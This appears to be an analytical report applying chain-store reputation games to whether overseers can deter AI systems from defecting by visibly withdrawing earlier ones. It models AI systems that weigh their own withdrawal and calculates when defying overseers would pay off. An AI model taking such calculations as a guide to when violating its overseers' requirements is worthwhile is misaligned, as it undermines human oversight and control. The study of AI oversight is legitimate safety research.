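# Can withdrawing deployed AI systems build a reputation for resolve?

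## What problem would a reputation for withdrawing AI systems solve?

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can switch the system off after putting it on sale, and some governments can press or order the company to do so. The usual purpose is to stop a harm that has begun. Withdrawal might also work as a threat. If an AI system chooses its actions partly by their consequences and would rather stay in use, the prospect of withdrawal gives it a reason to do what its makers require.

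A threat to withdraw an AI system deters misbehavior only if the system believes it, and the threat becomes harder to believe as the system becomes more valuable, because its makers would lose more by giving it up. One proposed remedy is for a company to build a reputation by withdrawing its earlier systems when they misbehave, visibly losing money each time, so that later and more valuable systems may come to expect the same treatment. The reasoning comes from the study of deterrence between states and from economics, where the chain-store game describes a shop chain that fights its first rivals at a loss to deter later ones.

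In this report, an *overseer* is a developer or regulator that can withdraw an AI system. *Withdrawal* means taking a deployed system out of use, for all or most users, earlier than the overseer would otherwise have retired it. *Defection* is a system's deliberate violation of its overseer's requirements. The *stakes* are what the overseer would lose by withdrawing a given system, and *resolve* is its willingness to accept that loss when a system misbehaves.

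### The credibility problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), the political scientist James Fearon restates classical deterrence theory's prediction that, other things equal, a challenger is less likely to attack the more it expects the defender to resist.

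A threat of withdrawal deters a system only if the system thinks withdrawal is likely enough. Suppose a system rates compliance at 0, defection that the overseer tolerates at +2, and defection that ends in withdrawal at −3. If it puts the probability of withdrawal at p, defection is worth 2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p on average, which is better than complying whenever p is below 0.4. The system's *deterrence threshold*, written b, is the lowest probability of withdrawal at which it does no better by defecting than by complying, so here b is 0.4. A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. If the system rated defection that ends in withdrawal at −30, b would drop to about 0.06. But a system that put the probability at zero would still defect, whatever the penalty.

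The overseer decides whether to withdraw a system after the system has defected. Withdrawal can't undo the defection, but it may prevent a repeat. If the likely harm of a repeat exceeds the system's value, the overseer will withdraw it anyway, so the threat is credible. The problem arises when the system is worth more than the harm it is likely to do. An overseer that considered only this system would then keep it, and a system able to work that out would put p near zero.

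Such cases become more common as AI systems become more valuable. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling incidents with advanced models, describes what a developer risks by withdrawing one. The developer could damage its reputation if customers' products break, lose revenue during the outage and afterwards if customers move to a rival, face legal claims if its contracts never reserved the right to withdraw, and lose ground to less cautious competitors. O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence to deepen as more people adopted the models and used them for more sensitive tasks. In their two examples of past shutdowns, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many people or products depended on either. They worried that companies would grow less willing to do the same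 with models that many other products relied on.

This credibility problem differs from the better-known question of whether people *could* shut an advanced AI down. Some people respond to worries about AI by saying that misbehaving agents can simply be shut down, and others reply that this may be harder than it looks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the second position needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. The credibility problem does not depend on them, because it concerns whether anyone would be willing to press the off switch, even if the switch worked perfectly.

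*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a commitment device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage over the AI. That favours starting early. Unfortunately, early systems are also the easiest for an overseer to give up.

### Five acts that news reports run together

Headlines about a company "pulling" or "halting" an AI can refer to any of five things, and the overseer gives up something different in each.

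| Act | What happens | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A deployed system goes out of use early, wholly or for most users | A working product and some of its customers' trust |
| Rollback | An earlier version takes the place of the current one | The improvement between the two versions |
| Pause in training | Work on an unfinished system stops for a time | Time, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
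| Cancelled release | A system never goes on general sale | Income it might have earned |
| Routine retirement | An old system goes out of use on schedule | Very little, if a better one is ready |

A rollback is technically a withdrawal, but a mild one, since customers keep a working service. The difference between a withdrawal and a cancelled release matters more. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, a day after a US directive barred foreign nationals from them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two months earlier, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, the company had kept another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected partners. The company held back its best work in both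 cases, but only the June suspension took away something paying customers were already using.

Some of these lines already appear in regulators' texts. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary".

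An overseer also has many less drastic options. The 2023 list by O'Brien and colleagues starts with blocking particular users and capping how many prompts they can send, then moves to filtering outputs, cutting back features and forbidding high-stakes uses, and ends with shutdown. Shutdown can mean removing a model from the market, powering down the machines, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves. The list applies only to models that developers serve from computers under their control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

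These lesser measures complicate the idea of a reputation for withdrawal. They are cheaper and often the sensible response. An overseer that always finds a filter good enough may be running its business well, but its *record*, meaning what later systems can learn of how it treated earlier misbehaviour, will contain filters and no withdrawals.

### What makes a signal costly

For simplicity, models of reputation usually assume two kinds of overseer. A *resolved* overseer prefers withdrawing a misbehaving system to tolerating it, even if there are no later systems to influence. An *ordinary* overseer loses something with every withdrawal and withdraws a system only to influence later ones. Outsiders cannot see which kind they face, and an ordinary overseer has every reason to claim to be resolved. An overseer's *reputation* is the probability that later systems assign to its being resolved,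 given its record.

Talk alone therefore proves little, and to be believed, a resolved overseer needs to do something an ordinary one would be unlikely to copy. International relations scholars call this a costly signal. The name is slightly misleading, because cost alone is not enough. Fearon showed that a signal carries information only if its expected cost is greater for the less resolved sender. A withdrawal can meet that condition, because a resolved overseer would rather withdraw than tolerate and so gains on balance, while an ordinary one loses.

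Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished costs that a leader *sinks* beforehand, such as the expense of mobilising troops, from costs that arise only if the leader backs down, such as punishment by voters for a broken promise. He called the second kind *tying hands*. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands) and large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs).

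The revenue an overseer lost in a past withdrawal is a sunk cost, because the overseer can't recover it whatever it does about the next system. A public promise to withdraw any system caught deceiving its users ties the overseer's hands, because the overseer suffers a loss only if it breaks the promise. Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that most real signals mix the two. A withdrawal probably does too, because it gives up revenue now and creates an expectation, and the overseer would later suffer some loss if it failed to meet that expectation.

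In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. An overseer that ties its hands faces an equivalent risk. If a system defects anyway, the overseer must either give up something very valuable or publicly break its word.

Quek identified two further types: installment costs, which the sender will incur in future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments on all four types, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs each made a sender more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when low. If withdrawals follow the same pattern, giving up a minor product would earn an overseer no credibility.

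Sunk costs have a deeper weakness when an unresolved sender wants to be believed as much as a resolved one does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case in which the United States tries to assure rival states that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive United States would gain even more from that reassurance than a restrained one, because it would win time to build up its advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so accepting the cost proves nothing. Overseers are in a somewhat better position, because withdrawing a system hurts an ordinary overseer more than a resolved one. But an ordinary overseer also wants compliant systems, and might give up one or two products to get them. Economists call it *pooling* when both kinds act alike and observers can't tell them apart.

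### How a withdrawal changes beliefs

How much one withdrawal should change a later system's mind depends on what it believed before, its *prior*, and on how likely each kind of overseer was to act that way. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new belief, the *posterior*:

posterior = (prior × chance that a resolved overseer withdraws) ÷ (chance that an overseer of unknown kind withdraws)

Suppose 20 of 100 overseers are resolved, so the prior probability that any one of them is resolved is 0.2. An early system misbehaves under each overseer. All 20 resolved overseers withdraw it, and so do a quarter of the 80 ordinary ones, another 20. Resolved overseers made half of the 40 withdrawals, so the posterior probability that an overseer who withdrew the system is resolved is 0.5.

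Suppose the system from before, with its threshold of 0.4, is now so valuable that no ordinary overseer would ever give it up. The probability of withdrawal is then the probability that its overseer is resolved, which is the overseer's reputation. The system defects if that reputation is 0.2, but complies if one earlier withdrawal has raised it to 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the share of ordinary overseers that make the first withdrawal, here one quarter. If withdrawing had been so easy that all 80 did it, there would be 100 withdrawals, 20 of them by resolved overseers, and the posterior would stay at 0.2. If it had been so hard that only 4 did it, the posterior would be 20 in 24, or about 0.83. Resolved overseers always withdraw in this example, so an overseer that visibly let a defection pass would have a reputation of zero from then on.

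Priors also matter in real crises, though nobody there has such exact numbers. According to Fearon, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought in July 1914 that Russia had about an even chance of intervening and that Britain was less likely to. Reports of Russian military preparations soon convinced him that Russia would probably fight. A fairly clear British warning on 29 July did not have the same effect, and some German leaders still doubted that Britain would enter the war until it declared war on 4 August. Fearon thinks the doubt was partly reasonable, because Britain would have had reason to sound willing to fight even if it wasn't.

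Two more things make it hard to infer resolve from a withdrawal. First, the motive may be unclear. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. If a company drops a model because it is expensive to run, outsiders may think the company is punishing the model. Second, new people with different aims can take over as overseers, so a signal that would be credible from a sender with fixed preferences may fail. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A withdrawal in 2026 may therefore not show how a company's later managers would act.

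### Two audiences

The audience that matters to the theory is a developer's later AI systems when the developer withdraws a system voluntarily, but the main audience for a regulator's withdrawals is the developers it watches. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider in such talks would want to know how often the Commission has gone beyond talks with other providers.

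The same withdrawal can mean different things to the two audiences. If a regulator orders a developer to take a model down, other developers learn something about the regulator, but a later AI system learns much less about the developer, because the developer may have had no choice.

Firms are an easier audience to reason about than AI systems. They have lawyers and budgets, they follow what happens to their competitors, and they lose money when they lose a product. Deterring AI systems this way assumes that they weigh consequences. A system would have to treat its own withdrawal as something to avoid, know or infer how its overseer treated earlier systems, and let that knowledge affect what it does. A system that does not choose its actions this way would keep misbehaving until somebody removed it, however much the overseer had given up in earlier withdrawals. Whether any AI systems do choose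 this way is an empirical question that game theory cannot settle.

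## How can punishing one challenger deter the next?

Economists use the chain-store game to study what punishing challengers achieves. A chain owns shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that loses money for both. The game assumes that each rival weighs the consequences and knows what happened in the earlier towns. In the AI version, the overseer is the chain, a series of AI systems are the rivals, and withdrawing a system is the equivalent of a price war.

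Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the game simple payoffs, which carry over directly:

| What happens | System's payoff | Ordinary overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The system complies | 0 | a (more than 1) |
| The system defects and the overseer tolerates it | b (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| The system defects and the overseer withdraws it | b − 1 | −1 |

Here b is the system's deterrence threshold, because a system that expects withdrawal with probability w gains b − w on average by defecting. Since a is more than 1, the overseer gains more from one compliant system than it loses from one withdrawal. The stakes are the same for every system in the line, a convenient assumption that is probably false for AI.

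*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) also applies game theory to AI oversight, but with a different aim. In its model, an AI chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the AI's action or shut it down. Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, the AI cannot gain from acting more autonomously at the human's expense. This guarantee depends on a designer setting up the rewards well. The chain-store game covers the case in which a system would gain by defecting and can predict the response only from what happened to its predecessors.

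### Why the threat unravels

Suppose there are ten systems and everyone knows that the overseer is ordinary. If the tenth defects, there is no later system to deter, so withdrawing it would only lower the overseer's payoff by 1. The overseer would therefore tolerate the defection, and the tenth system, expecting this, defects. Withdrawing the ninth would not deter the tenth, which will defect regardless, so the overseer would tolerate the ninth's defection too, and the ninth defects. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, the seventh, and so on back to the first, so all ten systems defect and the overseer withdraws none.

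Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called the gap between this logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the next rival should do if a chain faces 1,000 rivals and has fought all of the first 100. By Selten's logic it should enter, even though that logic has wrongly predicted the chain's response 100 times in a row.

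Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the failure of deterrence to what the rivals know. Each rival is certain that fighting is unprofitable for the chain, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on without end, so none of them can learn anything from how the chain treated earlier rivals.

The argument also depends on there being a last system to start from. Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that if the line of challengers never ends, a threat can be credible even when everyone knows the punisher's payoffs. An overseer that left one defection unpunished could lose the compliance of every later system. But the endless game has many other equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own), and the theory gives no reason to expect the one where the threat works.

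### A small doubt about the overseer

Kreps and Wilson kept the assumption that there is a last system, but made the systems uncertain about the overseer's payoffs. The systems initially assign a small probability to the overseer being resolved, meaning that it gets 0 from withdrawing a misbehaving system and −1 from tolerating one. A resolved overseer always withdraws a misbehaving system, and an ordinary overseer has to decide whether to do the same.

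The solution again starts with the last system. The overseer's reputation when a system makes its choice is p, and the number of systems left, including that one, is n. As before, w is the probability the system assigns to withdrawal, not knowing which kind of overseer it faces.

With one system left, only a resolved overseer would withdraw it, so w equals p. The system complies if p is above b.

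When two systems are left, an ordinary overseer has a reason to withdraw the first, because the last might then comply. Suppose the overseer's reputation is below b. If ordinary overseers never withdrew at this point, a withdrawal would prove resolve and the last system would comply, so an ordinary overseer would want to withdraw after all. If they always withdrew, a withdrawal would prove nothing and the last system would defect anyway, so the overseer would gain nothing by withdrawing. The only stable arrangement is for ordinary overseers to withdraw some of the time, just often enough that a withdrawal raises the reputation to exactly b, where the last system is indifferent between complying and defecting. That system then complies with probability 1/a. The ordinary overseer's expected gain is a × 1/a = 1, which equals what it loses by withdrawing, so it is indifferent too.

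Bayes' rule gives the numbers. Because a resolved overseer always withdraws, the reputation after a withdrawal is p ÷ w. Setting this equal to b gives w = p/b. The system with two left complies if w is above b, which means if p is above b². One step further back, a withdrawal has to lift the reputation to b², so w = p/b² and the threshold is b³. In general:

- A system with n left complies if the overseer's reputation is above bⁿ.
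- If the reputation is already above bⁿ⁻¹, an ordinary overseer withdraws for certain, because that reputation is enough to deter the next system.
- If the reputation is lower, and n is more than 1, an ordinary overseer withdraws with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p ÷ ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).

Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks fast as n grows, so when many systems are still to come, even a very small doubt is enough to deter a challenge. Kreps and Wilson noted that if b is 1/2 and the challengers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes fighting, they stay out whenever more than ten rounds remain.

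Even less doubt can be enough, since Paul Milgrom showed Kreps and Wilson that similar results hold when every challenger knows the chain's payoffs, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Likewise, an AI system that knew its overseer had no immediate interest in withdrawing it might still comply, because it would expect the overseer to withdraw it anyway to deter other systems.

Kreps and Wilson assumed that fighting never makes the chain look less tough to later rivals than giving in would. Without that assumption, they found odd equilibria in which even a resolved chain gives in, because later rivals would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. The assumption seems reasonable for people, but it also needs checking for AI systems.

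### Ten systems and one chance in ten

Take ten systems, b = 1/2, and a prior of 0.1 that the overseer is resolved.

| System | Systems left (n) | Threshold (bⁿ) | Chance of withdrawal if it defects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 6th | 10 to 5 | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1 | Complies |
| 7th | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | Complies |
| 8th | 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | Defects |
| 9th | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 if the overseer withdrew the 8th, otherwise 0 | Indifferent after a withdrawal, otherwise defects |
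| 10th | 1 | 0.5 | The overseer's reputation, at most 0.5 | Defects, unless the overseer withdrew both the 8th and the 9th, which leaves it indifferent |

The first seven systems comply because 0.1 is above their thresholds. The eighth system, which is third from last, defects because its threshold is 0.125. An ordinary overseer then withdraws it with probability (0.75 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25), which is 1/3.

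Out of every 100 overseers at this point, 10 are resolved and 90 are ordinary. All 10 resolved overseers withdraw the eighth system, and so do 30 of the ordinary ones. The chance of withdrawal was therefore 40%, below the 50% that would have deterred the system. Of the 40 overseers that withdrew, 10 are resolved, so their reputation rises from 0.1 to 0.25. That is exactly the ninth system's threshold, and the ninth system complies with probability 1/a. The other 60 overseers have shown that they are ordinary, so their reputation falls to zero. Selten's argument then applies to the rest of the game, and both remaining systems defect without punishment.

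An ordinary overseer earns 7a on average over the whole line, compared with nothing in Selten's version. Adding systems at the front of the line would only add ones that comply. For example, with 100 systems and the same prior, the first 97 would comply.

A single act of tolerance ends this deterrence. Suppose the first system defected by mistake. If the overseer withdrew the system, the overseer would lose 1 but keep the compliance of the next six systems, worth 6a. If it tolerated the defection, it would get 0 from then on. With a = 2, withdrawal would leave the overseer 11 better off. Kreps and Wilson accepted the criticism that they had made reputation very easy to destroy, and thought that reputation was powerful partly because it was fragile.

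The reputation's fragility is partly an assumption. Nobody expects an overseer to tolerate a defection so early, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what later systems should conclude if it does. Kreps and Wilson assumed that later systems would take it as proof of weakness. A milder reaction would still give the overseer a reason to withdraw the defecting system, but in this example the reputation has to fall below 1/16. If it stayed higher, the overseer would lose nothing later by tolerating an early defection, so it would prefer to do so. An overseer that can plausibly explain why it tolerated each defection, perhaps by saying that a new filter had solved the problem, therefore has less reason to withdraw any system.

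### Why a strong reputation leaves an empty record

In the example, the threat of withdrawal deters the first seven systems, so the overseer doesn't have to withdraw any of them. Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern in a more general model. As they made the rivals' doubts about the chain smaller and smaller, deterrence persisted while the probability of a price war fell towards zero.

This is a problem for the proposal to build a reputation by withdrawing early systems. The overseer's reputation stays at 0.1 through all seven systems, which comply because of their prior belief and not because of any record of withdrawals. Even if the first system defected by mistake, withdrawing it would not raise the reputation. Every ordinary overseer would also withdraw it to protect later compliance, so the two kinds of overseer would act alike, which is called pooling. The withdrawal would only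 keep the reputation from collapsing. In this game, a withdrawal can raise the reputation only near the end of the line, where ordinary overseers start to balk at it.

If an overseer withdraws systems often, its reputation probably isn't deterring misbehavior. The reputation may be too weak, or the systems may misbehave by accident, which no threat would prevent. The systems may also have too little information about the overseer's record for it to affect their choices. A record with no withdrawals is just as ambiguous. Systems may be deterred, none may have tested the overseer, or the overseer may have quietly let misbehavior go unpunished.

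An exception arises when the overseer is also unsure about the systems. Kreps and Wilson considered a case where some challengers would gain by entering even if the chain were certain to fight. If successive challengers are all of the same kind and each plays once, an ordinary chain fights the first few entries with substantial probability, to discourage deterrable rivals from posing as undeterrable ones. AI systems from a single developer may well be of the same kind, since they often share training methods and data. Early withdrawals would then make more sense, as tests of whether the systems respond to threats at all.

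The outcome is worse if the challenger is a single player with many turns and a reputation of its own to protect. Kreps and Wilson showed that the contest then turns into a game of chicken, in which both sides keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first.

### Different degrees of resolve

An overseer's resolve probably varies by degree, and Milgrom and Roberts's model allows for that. In it, a chain store almost always loses by fighting a rival, but the loss can take any value in a range, and rivals can't see it. Rivals also allow a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing the market. A chain that decides for itself fights if its loss is below a cut-off, which is higher when more towns remain to protect. Rivals therefore learn from each fight only that the chain's loss is below the cut-off for that town. By analogy, withdrawing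 an AI system early in a long line shows a little resolve, and withdrawing one when few systems are left to influence shows more.

Milgrom and Roberts also derived the largest loss a chain store would accept to keep its reputation when facing an endless series of challengers. Suppose the overseer values each system's compliance at 90% of the previous one's, because it comes later. If the threat of withdrawal deterred every system, the overseer would accept a loss of up to 9 times what it gains from one system's compliance. If one system in ten defected regardless, the limit would fall to about 4.3 times that gain, because the overseer would have to keep withdrawing systems that no threat could deter.

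A deeper worry about all these models is that their results depend on which doubt the theorist assumes. For instance, a small chance that the overseer *always tolerates* defection would change nothing in Selten's game. Kreps and Wilson suspected that the right choice of doubt could produce almost any outcome, and Wolitzky's lecture describes a 1986 theorem showing this for a broad class of games.

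Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got around this by asking how badly a patient player could do instead of working out exactly how everyone would behave. Their approach allows systems to consider many possible kinds of overseer, as long as they give some probability to a kind that always withdraws.

Suppose this probability is 0.1 and b is again 1/2, so a system defects only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is no more than 1/2. Each time the overseer withdraws a system that defected, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the overseer is the kind that always withdraws, from 0.1 to at least 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. A fourth doubling would take the probability above 1, so at most three systems can defect against an overseer that always withdraws, however long the line. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the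 general limit as ln(prior) ÷ ln(threshold), which here is 3.3.

Three withdrawals matter less to a patient overseer. With a = 2, the maximum average payoff per system is 2. An overseer that always withdraws averages at least 1.57 if it discounts each system's payoff by 5% relative to the one before, and at least 1.91 if it discounts by 1%. An ordinary overseer can copy this policy, so it earns at least as much in any equilibrium.

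This is the best theoretical support for building a reputation by withdrawal. Sceptical systems challenge the overseer early, each withdrawal surprises the rest, and the challenges stop after a few rounds. It comes with several qualifications, however:

- Levine and Fudenberg warned that the result needs modifying when players move in turn, because some differences between strategies never show. If a system complies, nobody sees what the overseer would have done to it. That does little harm here, since compliance is what the overseer wants.
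- The bound concerns what the overseer earns. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, showed that in many such games even an extremely patient player can depart from the tough policy a fixed share of the time, so a good average payoff doesn't guarantee consistent punishment.
- Each system has to care only about its own payoff. If successive systems acted as one patient player, for example because each cared what happened to its successors, they might put up with withdrawals now to win tolerance later. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can still hold if the punishment is already the worst that the overseer can do, as withdrawal is in this game, but only if the overseer is much more patient than the systems. With equal patience it can fail.

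### How a reputation fades

So far we have assumed that the systems see exactly what the overseer did, but a real record would be less clear. A company might withdraw a misbehaving model and call it a scheduled retirement, or retire an old model on schedule and let people think it was a punishment.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied a long-lived player whose actions others can observe only through noisy signals. They proved that such a player can't permanently maintain a reputation for doing something it would rather not do. The others will almost certainly eventually learn what kind of player it really is.

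A good reputation protects an overseer when it tolerates an occasional defection. Suppose an overseer has a reputation of 0.5, and later systems believe that even an ordinary overseer would withdraw 99% of the time. Suppose also that a withdrawal produces no clear public report 10% of the time, while tolerating a defection produces none 80% of the time. If no report appears after a defection, Bayes' rule lowers the overseer's reputation only from 0.5 to about 0.48, because a missing report is much more likely to mean an unreported withdrawal than tolerance. With perfect observation, tolerating the defection would have reduced its reputation to zero. An ordinary overseer can therefore tolerate an occasional defection with almost no loss of reputation. But if it keeps doing so, the missing reports accumulate, and the systems eventually work out that it is ordinary.

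This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's result that a patient player does well on average, counting from the start of the game, because that average can be high even if the reputation fades much later. Li and Pei note that the fading theorem does not establish how quickly the reputation fades. The theorem also assumes that the signals carry information about the long-lived player's conduct in every round, whatever the other side does. When systems comply, the overseer has nothing to punish, so it has no chance to lapse unnoticed. The theorem is therefore more of a worry for an overseer whose systems keep misbehaving than for one whose threat already works.

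A fading reputation can also recover. Cripps and colleagues suggested that lasting reputations need some source of fresh doubt about what kind of player is in charge. Changes of leadership can create that doubt, so although they cause Patell and Guest's type shift problem, they may help in the long run by giving each new team a reason to demonstrate its resolve. Limited memory has a less welcome effect in a model Wolitzky describes, where outsiders remember only the last several rounds and the long-lived player repeatedly builds up a clean record and then exploits it.

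Internal emails, court filings and the remarks of former employees can also reveal information about an overseer, beyond what its treatment of its systems shows. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds such information to the chain-store game by giving everyone a noisy clue after each round about whether the chain is tough. More rounds make a reputation more valuable, but they also bring more clues. The outcome depends on the cost of fighting. Up to a certain cost, a chain that faces enough rivals still deters the early ones, however small a chance they initially see that it is tough. Above that cost, a chain whose reputation starts low enough faces entry from the first rival, no matter how many are still to come. Revealing clues therefore do the most damage to overseers whose withdrawals are expensive, and these overseers already had the worst credibility problem.

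### What could make an overseer resolved

An ordinary overseer can imitate a resolved one only if systems think that resolved overseers might exist. Kreps and Wilson admitted that game theory can't supply that starting belief, so something in the world has to make it reasonable.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish players whose payoffs make them act in a certain way from players that follow a fixed strategy. Legal liability could create the first kind of overseer. In the game, an ordinary overseer gains 1 more from tolerating a defection than from withdrawing the system. If toleration brought an expected legal bill of more than 1, the overseer would prefer withdrawal even with no later system to deter. Conviction could have the same effect if the people in charge would hate to keep selling a system that had deceived its users. A law that required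 withdrawal after certain violations, or a company charter that gave the decision to a board with no stake in the revenue, would be closer to a fixed strategy. Both would still depend on the people behind them, since a government can decline to enforce a law and owners can sometimes rewrite a charter.

An overseer could also make withdrawal less disruptive. Kreps and Wilson mention earlier work on how a monopolist can make it worthwhile to fight a rival that has entered, such as by building extra capacity in advance. An AI company might similarly keep a tested older model ready to replace one it withdraws. If switching were better for the company than keeping the misbehaving system, even an ordinary overseer with no reputation to gain would withdraw the system.

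These measures can work without making withdrawal certain. Kreps and Wilson argued that when play is repeated, a firm's preparations need only make fighting possible and make rivals think it more likely to be profitable. In the ten-system example, a law that raised the prior from 0.1 to 0.3 would make the eighth and ninth systems comply, and only the tenth would still defect. Deterring the tenth would require a prior above 0.5, because an ordinary overseer would never withdraw the last system.

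## What does a cheap withdrawal reveal about an expensive one?

A company that gives up a product worth $100 million because the product misbehaved has shown that it will bear a loss of that size. This does not show a later system worth $10 billion whether the company would bear a loss a hundred times larger. The question does not arise in the basic chain-store game, because the stakes are the same for every system.

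The derivations and dollar examples in the next four subsections are original to this report. They extend Kreps and Wilson's game to rising stakes, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### If resolve holds at any price

Suppose everything the overseer can gain or lose grows by a factor g from each system to the next. An ordinary overseer loses 1 by withdrawing the first system, and that system's compliance is worth a. These amounts become g and ag for the second system, g² and ag² for the third, and so on. A resolved overseer still prefers withdrawal, however large the loss.

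The compliance thresholds, bⁿ for a system with n left, don't change as the overseer's stakes grow, because they depend only on the systems' own payoffs and Bayes' rule.

Growing stakes do change how a system behaves when the reputation is exactly at its threshold. There, an ordinary overseer must be indifferent between withdrawing the previous system and tolerating it. Measured in the previous system's stakes, the overseer loses 1 by withdrawing it and gains ag if the next system complies. The next system must therefore comply with probability 1/(ag), compared with 1/a in the basic game. With a = 2 and stakes that grow tenfold (g = 10), the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/20, because the gain is now large enough that a 1/20 chance of it offsets the loss from withdrawal.

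Kreps and Wilson's remark on discounting supports this. They found that if the chain values each period's profit at some fraction of the one before, and that fraction is above 1/a, only the rivals' mixing probabilities change in the equilibrium. Growing stakes act like a fraction greater than one, so growth alone does not destroy a reputation. But a steep decline can destroy one, because an ordinary chain gives in to its first rival if the fraction is below 1/(a + 1). With a = 2, an ordinary overseer would do the same if each system were worth less than a third of its predecessor, since too little future value would be at stake.

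The number of compliant systems can be misleading, however, because the later systems may hold most of the stakes. In the earlier example with ten systems and a prior of 0.1, the first seven comply and deterrence starts to fail with the eighth. If the stakes double with each system, those seven make up only 12% of the total stakes. If the stakes grow tenfold with each one, they make up 0.1%.

The result also assumes that the value of compliance grows as fast as the cost of withdrawal. Suppose instead that each system's compliance is always worth 2, while the cost of withdrawal starts at 1 and doubles with each system. Withdrawing the fifth of ten systems then costs 16, but compliance by the five systems after it is worth at most 10 to an ordinary overseer. No ordinary overseer would make such an expensive withdrawal, so an overseer that did would prove its resolve, and all five later systems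 would comply.

AI probably falls somewhere between the two cases. A more valuable system costs more to withdraw, but it can usually do more damage by misbehaving, so its compliance is worth more too. The cost of withdrawal and the value of compliance need not grow at the same rate, and if the cost grows faster, patience may not help. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, a weak reputation can't deter even early rivals once fighting costs exceed a certain limit. That limit stays finite however patient the chain is, although the value of deterring everyone forever grows without bound.

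### If resolve has a price

An overseer that would withdraw a $100 million product on principle may not withdraw a $10 billion one. Let r be the chance that an overseer resolved at today's stakes would still withdraw the last, costliest system. Let p be the overseer's reputation for resolve at today's stakes.

An ordinary overseer never withdraws the last system, so that system expects withdrawal with probability p × r. Early withdrawals can raise p, but p cannot exceed 1, so they cannot raise this probability above r. If r is below b, the last system defects.

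With r = 0.3 and b = 0.5, for instance, an overseer could withdraw one cheap system or a hundred, and the last system would still put its chance of being withdrawn at 0.3 or less. The last system already accepts that the overseer is resolved at low cost. It doubts that the overseer is resolved at high cost, and more cheap withdrawals provide no evidence about that.

A 0.3 chance would be more than enough for the system in the introductory example that rated withdrawal at −30. So whether the limit r matters depends on how negatively systems rate withdrawal as well as on the overseer.

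If no record can deter the last system, deterrence also weakens for the systems before it. An ordinary overseer gains nothing by withdrawing the ninth system if doing so would not deter the tenth. The ninth then becomes, in effect, the last, and the whole pattern moves one place earlier. With a prior of 0.1, and resolve that holds until then, the first six systems comply instead of the first seven.

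The limit is less strict if more systems will follow the one that is most expensive to withdraw. Overseers that have lost their resolve might still withdraw that system so that later ones comply. With r = 0.3 again and a perfect early record, if 2 in 7 of these overseers withdrew the system for this strategic reason, the total chance of withdrawal would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, which is just enough.

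Milgrom and Roberts's result for an endless series of challengers shows how large a loss such hopes could justify. In the earlier example, an overseer that valued each system's compliance at 90% of the previous one's would accept a loss of up to 9 times what it gained from one compliant system. If the stakes also grew by 5% per system, the limit would rise to about 17 times that gain, and with 10% growth it would be 99 times. If growth outpaced discounting, there would be no limit.

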